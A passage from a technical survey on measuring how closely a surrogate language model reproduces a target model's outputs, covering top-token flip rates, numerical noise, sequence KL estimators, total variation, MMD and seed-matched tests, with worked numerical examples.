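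Δ*z*(*v*) − Δ*z*(*a*) > *z*(*a*) − *z*(*v*).

The greedy choice changes only if the surrogate's errors raise another token's logit, relative to the leader's, by more than the original gap. In the password example, "refused" leads "hesitated" by 0.22. If the surrogate lowers "refused" by 0.10 and raises "hesitated" by 0.15, "hesitated" gains 0.25 and becomes the top token. If the surrogate raises every logit by 5, the greedy choice stays the same. "Complied" is 1.61 behind "refused", so it would take a much larger error to make it the top token.

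Rounding errors of similar size can change the chosen token at some points in a continuation but not at others. Du and colleagues found that the average logit gap was 0.04 at the points where TinyLlama's continuations diverged and 5.7 at comparison points in continuations that never diverged. The rounding errors inside the network were about the same size in both groups.

Agreement length depends on the target and the prompts as well as the surrogate. If the target's top two tokens often have nearly equal probabilities, agreement lengths will be short with almost any surrogate, so comparisons between surrogates should use the same target and prompts.

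Recording the target's logit gap at each first difference also helps, because a minor error and a serious one can give the same agreement length. A gap of 0.01 means the surrogate broke a near-tie the other way, which is much less serious than missing a token that had a logit lead of 5 in the target.

### Estimating flips from other measures

Reports on compressed models often give an average KL divergence but no flip rate. Felicio tested whether the flip rate can be worked out from the KL divergence, using 802 altered copies of 19 open models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on five collections of text. The alterations include quantization, pruning, removing whole layers and adding random noise to the weights. The study compared each copy with its original under teacher forcing, mostly on the original's greedy output.

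Average total variation was a good guide to the flip rate. The ratio of flip rate to average total variation had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. An average total variation of 0.05 therefore suggests that roughly 5% of top tokens change. If those flips were spread evenly, the mean agreement length would be about 19 tokens.

KL divergence was less reliable. A small error changes the logit gap and the total variation roughly in proportion to its size, but changes KL divergence in proportion to the square of its size. Halving the error therefore roughly halves the flips and quarters the KL divergence, so flips grow with the square root of KL divergence.

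Reports average KL divergence over tokens before anyone takes the square root, which can hide differences in the number of flips. Suppose two texts both have an average KL divergence of 0.01. In the first, every token has a KL divergence of 0.01, so the square roots average 0.1. In the second, one token in 100 has a KL divergence of 1 and the rest have zero, so the square roots average 0.01. The first text could then have about ten times as many flips as the second.

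In Felicio's data, the factor that converts the square root of KL divergence into flips ranged from 0.13 to 0.57, depending on the model and the text. It was lowest on maths solutions, where a few tokens account for most of the divergence. Felicio also compared pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. When the two copies came from different models and texts, ranking them by KL divergence gave the wrong order 10.8% of the time, compared with 1.3% for total variation. When both came from the same model and text, KL divergence gave the wrong order only 0.2% of the time.

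The ratio near one is an empirical pattern that a surrogate can break. The surrogate that was overconfident about refusal had a total variation of 0.20 and no flip. One that was overconfident at every position could have a large total variation and a flip rate of zero. Felicio explains the pattern by showing that compression errors act much like random noise on the logits, and warns that fine-tuned models and adapters should be checked separately.

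None of the 802 copies was an interpretable surrogate. A transcoder trained to compensate for earlier errors could well have errors that are more systematic than noise. There were exceptions even among compressed models. In a follow-up test with preregistered predictions, the median ratio for one new model on code was 0.91.

Felicio recommends counting flips when both models are available, since this takes no more work than computing a divergence. Total variation is more useful for interpreting someone else's results. Neither measures how far a rollout drifts after its first flip.

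### How well the target agrees with itself

A model's greedy output can change between runs because computers round numbers. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the result, and the order can depend on the hardware and on how many prompts the computer processes at once.

In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show this happening at a single token. In one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, and the two answers diverged at that token.

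Du and colleagues compared BF16 and FP16, two common 16-bit number formats. BF16 covers a wider range of values but keeps fewer digits. Across six models and three benchmarks, between 49% and 100% of prompts gave different outputs in the two formats. The 100% figure comes from models in the Qwen family that became numerically unstable in FP16, so it reflects that instability more than ordinary rounding. TinyLlama diverged on 59% to 70% of prompts, depending on the benchmark. Outside the Qwen family, the continuations that diverged typically did so after 34 to 50 tokens.

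Greedy outputs can diverge even when the number format stays the same. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. In BF16, the model gave at least two different outputs across the 12 runs for more than 90% of maths problems. In FP32, which uses 32 bits per number, it did so for only 2.2%. Two runs would differ on fewer problems than 12 runs do, so the 90% figure isn't directly comparable with the results for pairs of formats.

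The program used to run a model, called an inference engine, can also affect its greedy outputs. Pape and colleagues ran the same models with greedy decoding on five inference engines and compared the results with those from a standard reference program. On one maths benchmark, the choice of program changed a model's score by up to 16.6 percentage points. Part of the variation came from default settings that altered the logits, a configuration error that an evaluator can fix.

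One sensible approach is to remove as much of the noise as possible by running the target and the surrogate in FP32, on the same hardware and software. In Du and colleagues' tests, two runs of the target agreed on every prompt when both used FP32 throughout. Agreement fell to 88% to 89% when the weights had first been rounded to BF16 in one run and FP16 in the other, even though both runs calculated in FP32. The target and surrogate therefore need to load any weights they share from the same stored copy.

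At a minimum, the final logits should be in FP32. BF16 is so coarse that the top two tokens can tie exactly, and an arbitrary rule then picks the token. In Felicio's data, such ties occurred at a median of 1.16% of positions.

The second approach keeps the ordinary numerical noise and measures it. The evaluator runs the target in both BF16 and FP16, or at two batch sizes, and plots the survival curve between the two runs. If the surrogate's curve is close to this baseline, the surrogate diverges from the target about as quickly as the target diverges from itself under routine changes. If the surrogate's curve falls much faster, numerical noise doesn't fully explain the divergence. A baseline borrowed from another model or benchmark could be far too strict or too lenient.

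### Different text, same result

A short agreement length means that the wording changed early, but the result may still be the same. For example, renaming a variable can end token agreement on the first line of a program without changing what the program does. Du and colleagues tested this with HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems that come with tests. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters wrote identical token sequences in BF16 and FP16 for only 26.2% of the problems. When they ran the programs, the outcomes agreed on all but four problems (97.6% agreement). The model solves about half the benchmark, so the agreement doesn't come from failing everything in both formats.

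However, early differences can affect whether an answer is correct. The same model's answers to maths problems changed between right and wrong on 19% of prompts, although its overall accuracy was 27% in one format and 28% in the other. Digits were eight times more common among the flipped tokens than expected by chance, and a changed digit can easily change an answer.

The flip rate alone doesn't determine how much a model's accuracy changes. Felicio compared two pruned copies of one model that had nearly the same flip rate on maths problems. One was 33.3 percentage points less accurate than the original, and the other was 4.8 points more accurate.

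A long agreement length can mislead too. Two continuations might match for 300 tokens and then differ on whether the assistant refuses or complies. Greedy decoding also hides anything that is never the most likely choice. In the password example, the target and the surrogate that almost never complies both have "refused" as their top token, so their greedy continuations would never reveal the missing behaviour.

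## Divergence between continuation distributions when token probabilities are available

A model that samples can produce many continuations besides the greedy one. Its continuation distribution assigns a probability to every possible continuation. This distribution is too large to write out, but researchers who can read both models' token probabilities can use a sample of rollouts to estimate how far apart the models' distributions are.

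### From tokens to whole rollouts

Let *P* be the target's distribution over continuations of a prompt and *Q* the surrogate's. A rollout's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so the log ratio for a whole rollout is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens:

ln [*P*(rollout) / *Q*(rollout)] = Σ ln [*p*(token | prefix) / *q*(token | prefix)].

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The sequence KL divergence is the average of this log ratio over rollouts that the target writes. It breaks down into tokens in three steps:

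1. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so each position can have its own average.
2. At a given position, fix the prefix and average over the next token only. The result is the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions after that prefix.
3. Average that value over prefixes. They come from *P*, because the target wrote the rollouts.

This gives the chain rule:

KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ over positions of E[ KL(*p* ‖ *q*) after a prefix written by the target ].

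In the password example, the surrogate that almost never complies had a KL divergence of 0.37 on the first token. Suppose the two models behave identically after "refused" and "hesitated". After "complied", the target continues with "immediately" or "reluctantly" with probability 0.5 each, whereas the surrogate's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence at that second token is 0.51, but the target produces "complied" only one time in ten, so the sequence KL is 0.37 + 0.1 × 0.51, or about 0.42 nats.

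Estimating KL(*P*‖*Q*) requires rollouts only from the target. Researchers then run the surrogate over those rollouts in a single pass.

However, the sum is a KL divergence only if the surrogate's prediction at each position depends on the prefix alone. The selecting network in Bushnaq and colleagues' parameter decomposition can use later tokens, and if it does, the product of the surrogate's token probabilities is not a distribution over rollouts. A local replacement model, which copies its error corrections from the target, would score zero for the reason given earlier.

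A small sequence KL limits how much the surrogate's own rollouts can differ from the target's, even though a teacher-forced test was a poor guide to free running in Arora and colleagues' experiment. The difference is that sequence KL uses the target's own samples and adds up the divergence over the full length. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation between two distributions is at most √(KL/2). At 0.02 nats, no behaviour can differ in probability by more than 0.1 between the two models. At 2 nats the limit reaches 1, so the inequality guarantees nothing.

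### What each direction penalises

Putting the surrogate first gives KL(*Q*‖*P*), which adds up per-token divergences along the surrogate's rollouts. In distillation, researchers train a small student model to imitate a larger teacher. They call the divergence "forward KL" when the teacher comes first and "reverse KL" when the student does. Here the target corresponds to the teacher and the surrogate to the student, so KL(*Q*‖*P*) is the reverse KL.

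*Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) points out that the chain rule for KL requires prefixes sampled from the first model, so choosing a direction also determines which model generates the text. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, separate the two choices when training students, and note that the per-token terms add up to a sequence KL only when the prefixes come from that KL's first model. In the password example, measuring forward KL token by token on the surrogate's rollouts gives 0.37 instead of 0.42, because the surrogate hardly ever writes "complied". Such a mismatched measurement can still show whether errors accumulate, but its total isn't the divergence between the two continuation distributions.

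Forward KL penalises the student "for assigning low probability to any token the teacher considers likely" (*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, 2026), so it is good at finding behaviour that the surrogate has lost. Reverse KL penalises the surrogate for writing what the target rarely would, so it is better at finding behaviour that the surrogate has added.

Suppose a surrogate gets stuck in a loop in 5% of its rollouts, the target does so in one rollout in a million, and the two are otherwise identical. Forward KL is only about 0.05 nats, because the surrogate makes ordinary text just 5% less likely. Reverse KL is about 0.49 nats. For the surrogate that has almost stopped complying, forward KL is the larger of the two on the first token, at 0.37 nats compared with 0.10 for reverse KL.

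Even 0.49 nats is easy to overlook when the models also differ in many small ways. The loops are easier to spot in individual rollouts. Each looping rollout has a log ratio (surrogate over target) of about 10.8 nats, so sorting the surrogate's rollouts by log ratio should put the loops near the top. The average log ratio per token is less useful, since the target may also assign high probability to continuing a loop.

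Reverse KL requires a surrogate that can generate text by itself. If the surrogate can't, researchers can measure only forward KL, which is probably a poor measure of loops and derailment.

### Estimating the total

The simplest estimate is plain Monte Carlo. Researchers sample rollouts from the target, compute the log ratio of each one and average the results. The estimate is unbiased but can be very noisy.

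An estimate from a few rollouts can be negative, even though KL divergence is never negative. In the password example, the log ratio at the first token is −0.09 for "refused", −0.12 for "hesitated" and 4.6 for "complied". The true average is 0.37, but nine rollouts in ten give a negative value. A sample of five rollouts has a 59% chance of containing no "complied", in which case the estimate is below zero.

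*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) proposes a Rao-Blackwellized estimator, named after a theorem about reducing variance by averaging. It uses the same rollouts, but at each position it replaces the log ratio of the token sampled from the target with the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions, summed over the whole vocabulary. It then adds these values along each rollout and averages over rollouts.

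For the first password token, every rollout now gives 0.37. Over both tokens, nine rollouts in ten give 0.37 and one in ten gives 0.88. The standard deviation for a single rollout is 0.15, compared with 1.60 for plain Monte Carlo. The estimate can't be negative, because every term is a KL divergence.

The estimator takes little more computation than plain Monte Carlo. Both models already compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary when scoring a rollout, so it needs no extra passes through either model. It does need access to the full next-token distributions, whereas plain Monte Carlo needs only the probabilities of the tokens in the rollout.

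### Does the second estimator always have lower variance?

For a single token, replacing a random value with its exact average can't increase the variance, because it removes the noise from that draw and adds none. Amini and colleagues claim that the same holds for a whole rollout, but *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample.

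In the counterexample, the target outputs "ax" or "bx" with probability 1/2 each. The surrogate outputs "ax" or "bx" with probability 1/4 each and "bz" with probability 1/2. The table shows how each estimator builds up its value.

| Target writes | Plain: first token | Plain: second token | Plain: total | Averaged: first token | Averaged: second token | Averaged: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
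| ax | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 |
| bx | −0.41 | 1.10 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 1.10 | 1.24 |

Plain Monte Carlo gives the right answer, 0.69, on every rollout, because a low log ratio at the first token is always followed by a high one at the second, and the two cancel out. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator replaces the first log ratio with its average, which removes the cancellation. It is still right on average, but any one rollout gives either 0.14 or 1.24.

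The mistake in Amini and colleagues' proof is a step that replaces an independent rollout for each position with one rollout shared by all positions. This step is valid only if the terms at different positions are uncorrelated overall, and here they are not.

Let *D* be the plain estimate minus the Rao-Blackwellized one. According to Re and colleagues, the Rao-Blackwellized estimate has variance no higher than the plain estimate's exactly when the covariance between the plain estimate and *D* is at least half the variance of *D*. In the counterexample, the plain estimate never varies, so the covariance is zero and the condition fails.

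Such cases seem to be uncommon in practice. Amini and colleagues tested the estimator by comparing GPT-2 with a version fine-tuned to write positive film reviews, using 512 prompts and 4,000 rollouts per prompt. The average KL divergence was 6.76 nats. With one rollout per prompt, the estimator reduced the standard deviation of the estimate from 0.16 to 0.11.

Re and colleagues repeated the test with their own fine-tuned model, and the standard deviation fell from 3.32 to 2.05. This is a 62% reduction in variance, so plain Monte Carlo would need about 2.6 times as many rollouts to be as precise. Both standard deviations are larger than Amini and colleagues', probably because they are for one prompt rather than for the average over all 512.

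The reduction in variance differed a lot between pairs of models. For 256-token continuations from the same fine-tuned GPT-2, the variance fell by 14%. For Tülu-3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, before and after preference training, it fell by 23%. Between consecutive fine-tuning rounds of Google's Gemma-2, it fell by 89% to 94%, equivalent to using 9 to 17 times as many rollouts. The estimator helped most when the two models were close. This is encouraging for testing good surrogates, although none of these models was an interpretable surrogate.

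Plain Monte Carlo had the lower variance on 63 of 4,096 prompts, all of them from the Tülu-3 comparison. Re and colleagues therefore combine the two estimates, fitting the weights on other rollouts to keep the result unbiased. On those 63 prompts, the combined estimate lowered the median variance from 13% above plain Monte Carlo's to 3% below it. In the repeated GPT-2 test, it reduced the standard deviation from 2.05 to 1.90.

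A third estimator, which John Schulman popularised, is common in reinforcement learning software and appealing because it is never negative. It adds *Q*/*P* − 1 to each rollout's log ratio. This term averages to zero when *P* can produce everything *Q* can, but it becomes very large on a rollout that the surrogate finds far more likely than the target does. In Re and colleagues' test, it raised the standard deviation to 35.67. The estimator is therefore a poor choice for estimating the sequence KL of surrogates, at least in this form.

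### Why long rollouts are nearly always distinguishable

An average divergence of 0.01 nats per token is small, but it adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. We can estimate the corresponding total variation by assuming that a rollout's log ratio is roughly Gaussian, as it often is when it sums many small, weakly related terms.

Let *K* be the sequence KL. Under the target, the log ratio has mean *K*. Its variance must then be 2*K*, because the surrogate's probabilities have to add up to one. Under the surrogate, it has mean −*K* and the same variance. The best way to guess which model wrote a rollout is to check whether the log ratio is above zero, and this gives

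total variation = 2Φ(√(*K*/2)) − 1,

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. With *K* = 10, √(*K*/2) is 2.24 and Φ is 0.987, so the total variation is 0.97. The last column of the table assumes that each model wrote half the rollouts.

| Rollout length | Sequence KL | Total variation | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.1 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 100 tokens | 1 | 0.52 | 76% |
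| 1,000 tokens | 10 | 0.97 | 99% |

The models are equally close at each token in all three rows. Someone with both models' probabilities can tell their long rollouts apart unless the surrogate is almost perfect or its errors are confined to a small share of rollouts.

However, that person makes the guess by adding up a thousand slight preferences, such as one model choosing "about" a little more often than the other, and knows the exact size of each. An ordinary reader of a single rollout wouldn't notice most of them. Two models could have a total variation of 0.97 and still refuse the same requests equally often.

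Total variation is the difference in probability that the two models assign to the event that best separates them, and that event may be unimportant. Sorting rollouts into a few categories, such as "refuses" and "complies", cannot increase the total variation. But when the total variation over whole rollouts is close to 1, the models' refusal rates could still be identical or completely different.

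The Gaussian assumption also needs checking. Suppose the target answers in code in 1% of its rollouts, the surrogate gives each of those rollouts a log probability 1,000 nats lower than the target does, and the models otherwise match. The sequence KL is again about 10, but the total variation is only 0.01. A histogram of the log ratios would show that they aren't Gaussian, as long as the sample included some of the code rollouts.

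Researchers can also estimate total variation without the assumption by averaging max(0, 1 − *Q*/*P*) over target rollouts alone. A rollout contributes 0 if it is at least as likely under the surrogate as under the target, and 0.86 if its log ratio is 2. No rollout can contribute more than 1, so a few extreme ones can't dominate the estimate as they can with KL divergence.

### Choosing a number to report

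The total divergence over a sequence measures how far apart the two continuation distributions are, but it grows with length, so totals are comparable only between rollouts of similar length. Dividing by length makes the totals easier to compare and removes the saturation.

KL per token can be averaged in two ways, which can give different results. Suppose half the rollouts are 10 tokens long with a total KL of 0.1 nats each, and the other half are 1,000 tokens long with 50 nats each. Averaging within each rollout first and then across rollouts, as Piskorz and colleagues do in their training objective, gives 0.03 nats per token. Dividing the total nats across all rollouts by the total number of tokens gives about 0.05. The sequence KL, which is the average total per rollout, is about 25 nats. A report should give the sequence KL and the rollout lengths as well as the per-token average.

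An average also hides where the divergence occurs. Most of it could come from the single token where the target complies and the surrogate does not.

**Jensen-Shannon divergence.** This measure compares each model with an equal mixture of the two:

JS = ½ KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½ KL(*Q*‖*M*), where *M* = ½(*P* + *Q*).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence treats the two models alike and can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. It approaches that limit as rollouts get longer. Under the Gaussian assumption, it is 0.20 nats for the 100-token rollouts above and 0.66 nats for the 1,000-token ones.

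The sequence-level Jensen-Shannon divergence is not a sum of per-token divergences, because sampling from the mixture *M* means choosing one model at the start and generating the whole rollout with it, whereas a per-token mixture would in effect choose again at every token. Researchers can still estimate the sequence-level divergence from the log ratios, but they need rollouts from both models.

Averaged per token, Jensen-Shannon divergence is almost as unreliable as KL divergence for estimating how many top tokens change. In Felicio's data, the factor that converts its square root into top-token changes varied 3.6-fold across models and texts, almost as much as the factor for KL divergence. The factor for total variation, which was converted without taking a square root, varied only 1.33-fold.

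**Expected acceptance rate.** This is one minus the total variation between the two next-token distributions, averaged over positions. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, define it as the average over positions of

Σ min(*p*(token), *q*(token)), summed over tokens.

The name comes from speculative decoding with sampling, where the larger model accepts each drafted token with this probability. A rate of 0.99 means that the two models would pick the same token 99% of the time if their random draws were paired to agree as often as possible. Helcig and colleagues use 0.99 as their threshold for calling a compressed model's output distribution practically indistinguishable from the original's.

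On the target's rollouts, the expected acceptance rate is 1 − ε, where ε is the error rate in the earlier bound on accumulated disagreement. At an acceptance rate of 0.99, even with paired draws, differences build up as they do at a constant 1% flip rate, so only 37% of rollouts would still be identical after 100 tokens.

The expected acceptance rate is easier to interpret than KL divergence, and converting between them is imprecise. Helcig and colleagues report a compressed copy of Llama-3.1-8B with an average KL divergence of 0.004 and an expected acceptance rate of 0.994. Applying Pinsker's inequality to that KL divergence guarantees only that the rate is at least 0.955. If the KL divergence also averaged 0.004 per token over 1,000-token rollouts, the sequence KL would be 4 nats and the total variation, under the Gaussian assumption, about 0.84.

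The next table applies these measures to the first token of the password example.

| Surrogate | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon | Expected acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top two swapped | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.90 |
| Too sure of refusal | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.80 |
| Almost never complies | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.034 | 0.90 |

Only forward KL clearly distinguishes the surrogate that has almost stopped complying. If that surrogate's probability of complying fell from one in a thousand to one in a million, forward KL would rise to about 1.06, but the expected acceptance rate would still be 0.90. Helcig and colleagues consider the acceptance rate's insensitivity to rare tokens an advantage, and it may be one for compression. But it gives an auditor looking for rare behaviour a reason to report forward KL as well.

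None of these measures needs a self-agreement baseline with new seeds, because scoring the target against itself gives identical probabilities, and every log ratio is exactly zero. For a very close surrogate, the baseline from running the target in two number formats is still useful, because rounding changes the probabilities.

### Endings, length limits and zero probabilities

The chain rule still works when rollouts differ in length, as long as the end marker counts as a token. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) and Amini and colleagues both count it as one. A model can produce nothing after the end marker, so later positions add nothing to the sum.

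Leaving out the end marker can hide a large difference between models. Suppose two models choose their words identically, but at each step the target stops with probability 0.01 and the surrogate with probability 0.005. The surrogate's rollouts are twice as long on average, at 200 tokens instead of 100. The sequence KL is about 0.19 nats with the end marker included and zero without it.

If researchers cut rollouts off at 256 tokens, the total KL covers only those tokens, and the KL over full sequences can be larger but never smaller. As with agreement length, a report should give the length limit and the share of rollouts that reached it.

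Zero probabilities are a more serious problem for KL divergence. *Latent Memory Palace* (2026), which uses the chain rule to train a model for control tasks, requires the second distribution to give some probability to everything the first can produce. Forward KL is infinite if the surrogate gives zero probability to even one continuation that the target might write, and reverse KL is infinite if the surrogate can write something that the target can't.

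A model's raw probabilities are never exactly zero, except through rounding, but top-p sampling sets some of them to zero. With *p* = 0.95, the target in the password example keeps all three words because its top two add up to only 0.9. The surrogate that almost never complies drops "complied" because its top two add up to 0.999. This filtering raises forward KL from 0.37 to infinity.

Some evaluators replace zero probabilities with a tiny constant, but the constant then largely determines the KL divergence. For a token with probability 0.1 under the target, a constant of 10⁻⁶ adds 1.2 nats and a constant of 10⁻¹² adds 2.5. It is better to compute KL divergence from unfiltered probabilities, on rollouts sampled without filtering. Re and colleagues do this at temperature 1 and in FP32. If the filtered behaviour is what matters, total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence stay finite, and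 researchers can separately report how often the target generates text the surrogate can't.

Summing over only the most likely tokens saves memory but causes a smaller version of the same problem. Helcig and colleagues keep the original model's top 10 tokens. This can only underestimate the expected acceptance rate, because the omitted tokens could not have lowered it. Felicio keeps the top 64 and adds one combined entry for all the others. In that study, using the full vocabulary increased KL divergence by a median of only 0.3%. But a combined entry can hide shifts in probability between unlikely tokens, so using the whole vocabulary is safer when searching for rare behaviour.

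## Comparing distributions from generated text alone

Researchers can compare the text two models generate when they can't use both models' token probabilities, which sequence KL requires. A company that runs a closed model may provide only its generated text. A surrogate may also split text into different tokens from its target, so the two sets of probabilities don't line up.

Comparing texts also lets researchers treat two wordings as the same, which token-level KL can't do.

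### Maximum mean discrepancy step by step

If two models write alike, a text from one should resemble a text from the other as much as it resembles a second text from the same model. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far this fails. It needs a kernel, which is a function that scores how similar two texts are:

MMD = average similarity within the target's texts + average similarity within the surrogate's texts − 2 × average similarity between the two sets.

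*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses MMD to check whether companies that host open models run the published weights. Its main kernel, the Hamming kernel, counts the positions where two completions have the same token.

Suppose the target's three answers to a prompt are "I cannot say", "I cannot help" and "I must refuse", and the surrogate's are "I can help", "You can ask" and "I can say". The similarity between two answers is the share of the three word positions at which they match.

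1. The target's three pairs match at 2, 1 and 1 positions, an average similarity of 0.444.
2. The surrogate's three pairs match at 1, 2 and 1 positions, also 0.444.
3. The nine pairs with one text from each model match at 8 of 27 positions, or 0.296.
4. The MMD is 0.444 + 0.444 − 2 × 0.296 = 0.296.

A positive value could be due to chance, so the evaluator runs a permutation test. The evaluator pools the six texts, splits them into two groups of three in each of the ten possible ways, and recomputes the MMD each time. The real grouping gives the highest MMD, 0.296, and the next highest is 0.111. The p-value is the share of groupings with an MMD at least as large as the real one. Only the real grouping qualifies, so the p-value is 0.1.

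With three texts per model, the p-value can't go below 0.1, so this test can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold, however different the models are. With four texts per model, there are 35 groupings and the p-value can be as low as 0.03.

Larger samples can be grouped in too many ways to list, so evaluators try a random selection. Gao and colleagues mostly used a different method. They drew both sets from the reference model 1,000 times and recorded the MMD each time to see how large it gets by chance. This requires many more samples from the reference model, and the permutation test detected differences about as often. When there are several prompts, they compare only completions of the same prompt and average the results.

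### How the kernel limits the test

An exact-match kernel, which scores 1 for identical texts and 0 for all others, can detect any difference given enough samples. But long texts rarely repeat, so small samples may contain no matches. In one of Gao and colleagues' comparisons, the Hamming kernel detected a copy with 4-bit weights in 93% of tests, compared with 5% for the exact-match kernel.

The Hamming kernel misses some differences at any sample size, because its MMD depends only on how often each token appears at each position. For example, a target might label a request and then act, writing "harmful, refuse" half the time and "harmless, answer" the other half. A surrogate that writes "harmful, answer" and "harmless, refuse" equally often pairs each label with the wrong action, but the MMD is zero because each word is just as frequent at each position.

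The kernel also reacts strongly to shifts in position. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that a hosted copy of a Mistral model failed the MMD test every time because it left out the space at the start of each answer. With the space restored, the copy failed 21% of the time, compared with 14% for the same model on a different processor.

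The Hamming MMD also gives little weight to rare behaviour. For a single token, it equals the sum of the squared differences in probability. In the password example, it is 0.08 for the surrogate that puts too much probability on refusal, 0.02 for the one with its top two tokens swapped, and 0.015 for the one that almost never complies, so the surrogate missing the rare behaviour gets the best score.

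Researchers can choose a kernel to suit the behaviour they care about. If the kernel equals 1 when both texts comply and 0 otherwise, the MMD is the squared difference between the two compliance rates. This is about 0.01 for the surrogate that almost never complies and 0 for the other two. This kernel ignores everything about the texts except whether they comply.

### Samples and power in Model Equality Testing

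The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference. To measure it, Gao and colleagues compared models with copies that had lower-precision weights or a watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. They used 25 short Wikipedia extracts in five languages as prompts, and the models wrote up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. With an average of 10 completions per prompt, or 250 from each model, median power was 77.4% at a significance level of 0.05.

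The median hides large differences between models. The table shows how often the test rejected equality for some of them.

| Model | 4-bit copy | 8-bit copy | Same model, new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama-3 70B | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12% | 6% | 6% |

The last column is the false alarm rate. For Gemma-2 9B, the test rejected the 8-bit copy no more often than it rejected the model itself.

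Models with different tokenizers have to be compared character by character, which lowers the test's power. Even so, the test distinguished models from different families every time. Within the Llama family, its power ranged from 53% to 100%. The test also detected a change in temperature from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5 in at least 97% of tests, so a surrogate with the wrong decoding settings will fail for that reason alone.

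### Using one model's probabilities or a shared seed

Often the evaluator has one model's probabilities but not the other's. The rank-based uniformity test that Zhu and colleagues propose uses them in four steps:

1. For each prompt, draw one response from the model under test and 100 from a reference model.
2. Score every response by how highly the reference model ranks its tokens. The score is the average logarithm of each token's rank, so a response made up entirely of top choices scores zero.
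3. Find where the single response falls among the 100. If it scores higher than 73 of them, its position is 0.73.
4. Check whether the positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across all prompts, as they should be if the models are the same.

If a surrogate is more predictable than its target, its positions cluster near zero. For a closed target, the two models can swap roles, so that the surrogate supplies the probabilities and the 100 responses, and the target needs to answer each prompt only once.

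Zhu and colleagues tested the method on three models by mixing responses from an altered copy with responses from the original, and averaged the power over all mixing proportions. For 4-bit copies, average power was 0.39 to 0.64 for the rank-based test and 0.21 to 0.63 for MMD. For 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral, it was below 0.1 for both tests.

Each test used 100 responses from the altered model. The rank-based test spread them over 100 prompts and MMD over only 10, which may explain part of the rank-based test's lead. The rank-based test also reduces each response to one number, so it can miss a surrogate whose responses are different but equally typical under the reference model.

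*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) removes most of the randomness by giving both models the same seed. A common sampling method adds a random number to each logit and picks the token with the largest total. Suppose the random numbers in the password example are 0.3, 0.9 and −0.2. The target's logits of 1.61, 1.39 and 0 become 1.91, 2.29 and −0.2, so it picks "hesitated". If the surrogate picks "refused" with the same random numbers, the score for that token is the gap between the target's totals for the two words, 0.38. If the surrogate also picks "hesitated", the score is zero.

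With independent draws, the surrogate with its top two tokens swapped matches the target 41% of the time, and the target matches itself 42% of the time. With shared random numbers, the figures are 89% and 100%, so the difference is much easier to detect.

In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, about 300 tokens were enough to identify a 4-bit copy almost perfectly. Detecting that a model's intermediate results were stored in 8 bits took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The second figure isn't directly comparable with the rank-based test's failure on 8-bit weights, because it applies to intermediate results rather than weights.

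This method requires one model's weights and the other model's seed and exact sampling procedure. It also replays one model's text through the other, so it has the usual limits of teacher forcing.

| Comparison | Needed from one model | Needed from the other |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | Several completions per prompt | Several completions per prompt |
| Rank-based test | One completion per prompt | About 100 completions per prompt, and token probabilities |
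| Seed-matched comparison | Completions, seeds and sampling procedure | Weights |

### Embeddings decide which differences count

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar texts get similar lists. Researchers can use embeddings to compare texts by content or style instead of by exact tokens.

Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, developed the best-known measure of this kind to compare machine-written text with human text. For a surrogate, the target's rollouts would take the place of the human text. The procedure is:

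1. Collect texts from both sources. Pillutla and colleagues generated 5,000 for each setting they tested.
2. Embed every text. They used GPT-2 Large.
3. Sort all the embeddings together into clusters, 500 by default.
4. Count how many texts from each source fall into each cluster, which gives two histograms.
5. Compute the KL divergence from each histogram to a range of mixtures of the two, where Jensen-Shannon divergence uses only the equal mixture.
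6. Combine the results into one score between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the histograms are identical.

GPT-2 scored 0.02 with greedy decoding, 0.88 with ordinary sampling and 0.94 with top-p sampling. These scores have no fixed meaning because they depend on a scaling constant that the user chooses, but changing the constant doesn't change how the measure ranks models.

*On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) shows that the KL divergence between clusters can never exceed the KL divergence between the texts themselves, because clustering ignores differences within a cluster. The size of the gap depends on how the texts are clustered. For the surrogate that almost never complies, the full KL divergence is 0.37. If "refused" and "hesitated" share a cluster and "complied" has its own, the value is still 0.37.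 If "hesitated" and "complied" share a cluster instead, it drops to 0.005.

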